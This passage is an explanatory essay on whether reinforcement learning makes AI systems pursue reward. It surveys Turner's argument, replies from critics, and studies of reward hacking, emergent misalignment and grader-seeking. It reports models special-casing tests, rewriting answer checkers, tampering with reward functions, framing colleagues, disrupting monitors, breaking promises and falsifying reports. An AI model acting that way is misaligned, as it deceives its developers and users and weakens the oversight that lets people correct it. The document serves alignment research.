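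Adding an action to the robot example shows how this differs from selecting the policy with the highest J. Suppose the robot can also throw a cloth over the kitchen sensor, which then gives 10 points. Before training, the robot sweeps on about half its visits to the kitchen, switches off on about half, and covers the sensor once in 10,000 visits. Its average reward in the kitchen is about 2.

If each action has its own softmax parameter, the exact gradient for that parameter is the action's probability times its advantage:

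- For sweeping, it is 0.5 × (4 − 2) = 1.
- For covering the sensor, it is 0.0001 × (10 − 2) = 0.0008.

Both parameters rise, but the one for sweeping rises 1,250 times faster. With exact gradients and enough time, the robot would end up covering the sensor, since that gives the highest J. When gradients are estimated from samples, a batch of 1,000 visits has only a 10 per cent chance of including one where the robot covers the sensor. Until the robot tries covering the sensor, training makes that action rarer. By the time the robot sweeps on 99 per cent of visits, it covers the sensor on about one in 50,000.

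Turner makes the same point about theorems that guarantee convergence to the best policy. These theorems typically require the agent to try every action, and he notes that a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

The mathematics doesn't determine how an update changes behaviour in other situations. An update can even change the probability of an answer that never appeared in the data, like "Yes" in the previous section. Turner originally wrote in his essay that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. He later corrected this because it isn't true in general, and now says that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations.

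Turner's further conclusion, that deep reinforcement learning agents won't "intrinsically and primarily" value reward, is therefore a prediction about generalisation. He gives two main reasons for it. First, an agent learning to put rubbish in a bin is probably processing information about rubbish and bins, so the updates strengthen behaviour related to them. Second, if the agent later becomes capable enough to understand its own training, it would have a reason not to press its reward button, because doing so could turn it into an agent that no longer cares about rubbish. Both reasons are plausible, but neither has been proved. Turner also expects some agents to value reward to a lesser degree.

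### Agents that plan for reward

In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, which learn what to do without searching a model of the environment. A planner instead uses such a model to predict the results of possible actions, including ones it has never tried, and takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

A planning robot that understood how the dirt sensor worked could cover it on its first visit to the kitchen, without ever having been rewarded for doing so, because its program compares plans by their predicted reward. Jacob Cannell argues in a comment on Turner's essay that an agent able to predict how training will change it should also be able to predict reward, and would normally pursue it.

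Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans over every computable environment, maximises reward, but he doubts that training produces anything like it. Another commenter, Steve Byrnes, thinks the claim should be weaker for agents that plan with learned values, saying only that they won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. His reason is that an agent may come to value completing the task while doing so still brings reward, and once it is capable enough, it may avoid experiences that would change what it values.

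The distinction also matters for language models, because a model trained with PPO can still write out a plan before it acts. PPO doesn't specify the plan's goal, which could be working code or a high score, depending on what the model has learned.

### Does selection favour policies that pursue reward?

The most direct objection to Turner is that training keeps whatever gets more reward, so it should favour policies that try to get reward. He answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. He also points out that evolution selected for reproductive success but produced people with many other aims.

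Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to do better by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. He therefore expects gradient descent to select policies that do this over time. He also considers humans weak evidence on this question, because human brains do much more than search for policies with high reward.

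In the same discussion, Lukas Finnveden pointed out that reward and task rarely coincide perfectly. A model trained on human feedback can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer the rater will like most. Suppose answers that do the task well get an average score of 0.95, and answers chosen to please the rater get 0.96. If one parameter determines how often the model takes each approach, the gradient towards pleasing the rater is proportional to the difference, 0.01. This is about a hundredth of the gradient that would favour doing the task well over giving answers that score 0, but its direction stays the same for as long as the difference lasts.

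Byrnes replied that other influences can outweigh such a small difference. Regularisation, for instance, may favour a policy with slightly lower reward. The argument from selection is therefore strongest when training is long and raters often make predictable mistakes, and weakest when the task and the score nearly always agree.

Language models also differ from Turner's robot in that they have been trained on text about reward, graders and tests before reinforcement learning starts. Reasoning about a score can therefore occur early in reinforcement learning and be reinforced. Turner wrote in 2022 that he hadn't yet analysed this case. He has since said that it makes him think direct pursuit of reward is more likely, although he still doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce such pursuit spontaneously.

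An agent may also pursue a score without valuing it. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* describes a thought experiment in which aliens train a captive human to predict alien text and operate on the human's brain after each mistake. The captive notices the answer key and copies from it to avoid surgery. This shows that pursuing a score can be useful to an agent with another goal. But a commenter points out that the captive had goals before training began. Whether a language model has comparable goals before reinforcement learning is a separate question.

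People disagree partly because they mean different things by "target". Turner notes in the same essay that researchers do aim for high reward when they design learning algorithms. A critic who calls reward the target of reinforcement learning may be talking about the training process, while Turner is talking about the trained policy. Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote an earlier paper on how trained models can acquire their own objectives, told Turner that calling reward an "objective" was only a choice of words. That paper's account of deception already assumed that training reinforces what a model is doing.

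### Is reward hacking evidence of pursuing reward?

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring method, for example by writing code that recognises the tests instead of solving the problem. When language models began to do this often, people asked Turner whether this proved him wrong.

Turner replied that the term "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour. Specification gaming is finding an unintended way to produce an output that scores well. Reward optimisation is trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function. Turner regards nearly all observed hacking as specification gaming, which his essay was not about. He cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually trained Claude on tasks leading up to tampering with its own reward function. Claude tampered in well under 1 per cent of trials.

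Turner also thinks that a model's written reasoning can't establish whether it values reward itself. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating something it has read about AI, pursuing another goal that reward would serve, or valuing reward itself.

With this distinction, his original claim can still be true, but it is less reassuring. A programmer whose tests pass on broken code has the same problem whether the model was pursuing a high score or had only learned a trick. It would be more useful for the programmer to know whether learning one trick leads to others.

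### How hacking spreads beyond the training tasks

In several experiments, agents trained on reward did come to pursue it. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on over a thousand examples of harmless hacking in short tasks, such as writing poetry and coding simple functions. The models went on to hack in new ways. In some cases they also showed emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to bad behaviour in unrelated situations.

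The starting model affects how far reward hacking spreads to new exploits. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a library of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. After learning some of the exploits, GPT-OSS models used others more often whether or not they were asked to, while Qwen models did so only when explicitly asked.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) gives models number puzzles along with the program that checks the answers, so a model can either solve the puzzle or rewrite the checker. The paper reports that models learned to cheat when as little as 1 per cent of the fine-tuning data contained such cheating. The cheating resurfaced during later reinforcement learning, which amplified it and spread it beyond the original puzzles.

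The best-known result comes from a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues. Models that learned to hack coding tasks in Anthropic's production training environments later misbehaved in unrelated tests. Outsiders could not repeat the study exactly because they had no access to Claude's parameters or those environments.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) reproduced it at the UK AI Security Institute with open models. In one version, a prompt described three possible hacks and asked the model not to use them. Each of the four models learned to hack under most strengths of the KL penalty.

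In another version, the researchers fine-tuned models on about 70,000 invented documents describing the hacks, then trained them without hints. The two Olmo models learned to hack, but the two GPT-OSS models did not. The table shows how often the Olmo models misbehaved on two of the six tests, and the average across all six.

| Model and run | Average of six tests | "Frame Colleague" test | "Monitor Disruption" test |
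|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

In the first run, "Frame Colleague" accounts for more than four-fifths of the 12.8 per cent average, so misbehaviour was not equally common everywhere. The researchers also trained comparison models in the same environments with the hacks disabled. The larger Olmo model misbehaved significantly more than its comparison model. The evidence of a difference was weaker for the smaller model, whose comparison model had also drifted towards misbehaviour.

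The invented documents may have caused some of the effect, because they made two of the four models misbehave more before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic's study had not found this. Golechha and colleagues conclude that hacking was consistent in their experiments but wider misalignment was not. Their results support Anthropic's finding that the two can be connected, but don't show that hacking reliably leads to wider misalignment.

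### Can correct labels still teach hacking?

In these experiments, training rewarded or demonstrated hacking, but Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) found in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* that hacking could increase even when every training answer was honest. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one test was wrong, so the only way to pass every test was to write a special case for the wrong one. When the prompt told the model to pass the tests even if that required a special case, 28 per cent of its answers were hacks.

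The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones and checked them with another language model and by hand. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the resulting 146 answers without the prompt that had encouraged hacking. The model then hacked more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When they left the prompt in, training on honest answers reduced hacking.

A likely cause is the reasoning that came before the honest code. In half of the reasoning texts the model mentioned the tests, in 32 per cent it said it intended to pass them, and in 20 per cent it noticed that a test was wrong. Training with the prompt removed taught the model to think about the tests unprompted. Among other models trained on the same answers, hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with. In every model, though, removing the prompt led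 to more hacking than leaving it in.

Turner sees the result as support for his view that the reasons behind a rewarded action affect what a model learns. The experiment supports this less directly than it may seem to, because it used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the reasoning text itself. One commenter pointed out that strengthening a written line of reasoning is different from strengthening the hidden computation that produced it, because the gradient reinforces whatever makes the same words easier to produce. The researchers also didn't test training on the code alone. The experiment does show that correct labels on the final answers don't guarantee good behaviour, even on new problems of the same kind.

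Developers can also change the training prompt to reduce unwanted behaviour. Inoculation prompting explicitly asks for the behaviour in the training prompts, and the model then learns to do it less elsewhere. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested this method in four settings. *Countdown-Code* told two Qwen models about the loophole during training. They exploited it almost every time and earned near-perfect reward, but they almost never exploited it at test time without the instruction.

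According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic's risk reports describe using inoculation prompting to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but other research found that it only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

### Measuring sensitivity to the grader

A model that follows the grader and one that follows the developer behave the same whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tell the two apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) by changing what a model believes about its grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. This definition covers both models that value approval for its own sake and models that seek it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification.

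The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, fine-tune two copies of a model on invented documents. For one copy, the documents claim that the grader rewards one style of code and that users prefer another. For the other copy, the preferences are reversed. If both copies write in the style the grader supposedly rewards, the model's beliefs about the grader influence it more than its beliefs about users. Fine-tuning has an advantage over stating the preferences in a prompt, because a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test.

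They first tried the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified whom each model had been trained to please, except for the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

They then applied it to checkpoints (saved versions) from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the grader's average influence grew during training, whether the documents put it in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The results changed little when the documents put two of those three in conflict with each other.

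In another test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The documents described the grader and OpenAI's leadership as having opposite preferences about honesty. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
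| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its promise, even though, according to the same documents, the leadership wanted the task finished. The gap also widened in a second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports.

Training on hackable tasks had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to cheat by editing test files. On short Python tasks, the hacking version of gpt-oss-120b shifted 86 percentage points towards the grader's preferred style, while the original model shifted 33. The hacking version of Kimi K2.5 shifted 15 points, and the original shifted 2. The invented documents never mentioned the hacks these models had learned, so Højmark and colleagues infer that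 training had taught the models a broader tendency to satisfy the grader.

These results contradict the idea that reinforcement learning leaves a model with only habits unrelated to the grader. But they don't show that the models are reward optimizers by Turner's definition, because no test made a model choose between getting reward and completing the task. In the promise test, breaking the promise also completed the task, and the coding tests concerned only style.

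The evidence about o3 also comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and fine-tuning on documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. The researchers tested several other explanations for the rise, such as later checkpoints absorbing the documents better, and found none that accounted for it.

Studies of other models' internals provide some evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5's internal representations distinguish environments that are easier to hack from harder ones. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that, outside training, METR and Redwood found agents in a hacking evaluation working for days to trick its scorer.

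### What a model trained on preferences might pursue

A chatbot trained with a reward model fitted to people's stated preferences could learn to help the user, to sound helpful, or to give whatever answer it expects the grader to prefer. For a simple factual question, all three would usually lead to the same answer. Training on such questions could therefore bring the loss close to its minimum and the reward to near its maximum without revealing which of the three the chatbot had learned.

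Chatbots with different goals could give different answers when a user asks for comments on a business plan with a flaw that most raters would miss. A chatbot that tries to help points out the flaw, while one that tries to sound helpful may praise the plan. One that aims for a high score from the grader may do either, depending on whether it expects an expert or an ordinary rater to score the answer.

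Making the reward model more accurate would improve what training rewards, but it wouldn't determine which of these the chatbot pursues. Even with a perfect reward model, a chatbot that follows the grader could behave well throughout training and differently once it believed that nobody was scoring it. Conversely, even with a flawed reward, the robot can learn to keep the floor clean if it never tries covering its sensor with a cloth, which would have produced more reward.

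Developers therefore need tests in which the possible aims lead to different behaviour. Ordinary safety tests may not be enough, because a model that follows graders can treat the test as another grader. In transcripts collected by Højmark and colleagues, one model wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Fine-tuning a model to change its beliefs makes it harder for the model to treat a test this way, but the researchers doubt that the method will keep working if future models learn to recognise planted beliefs.
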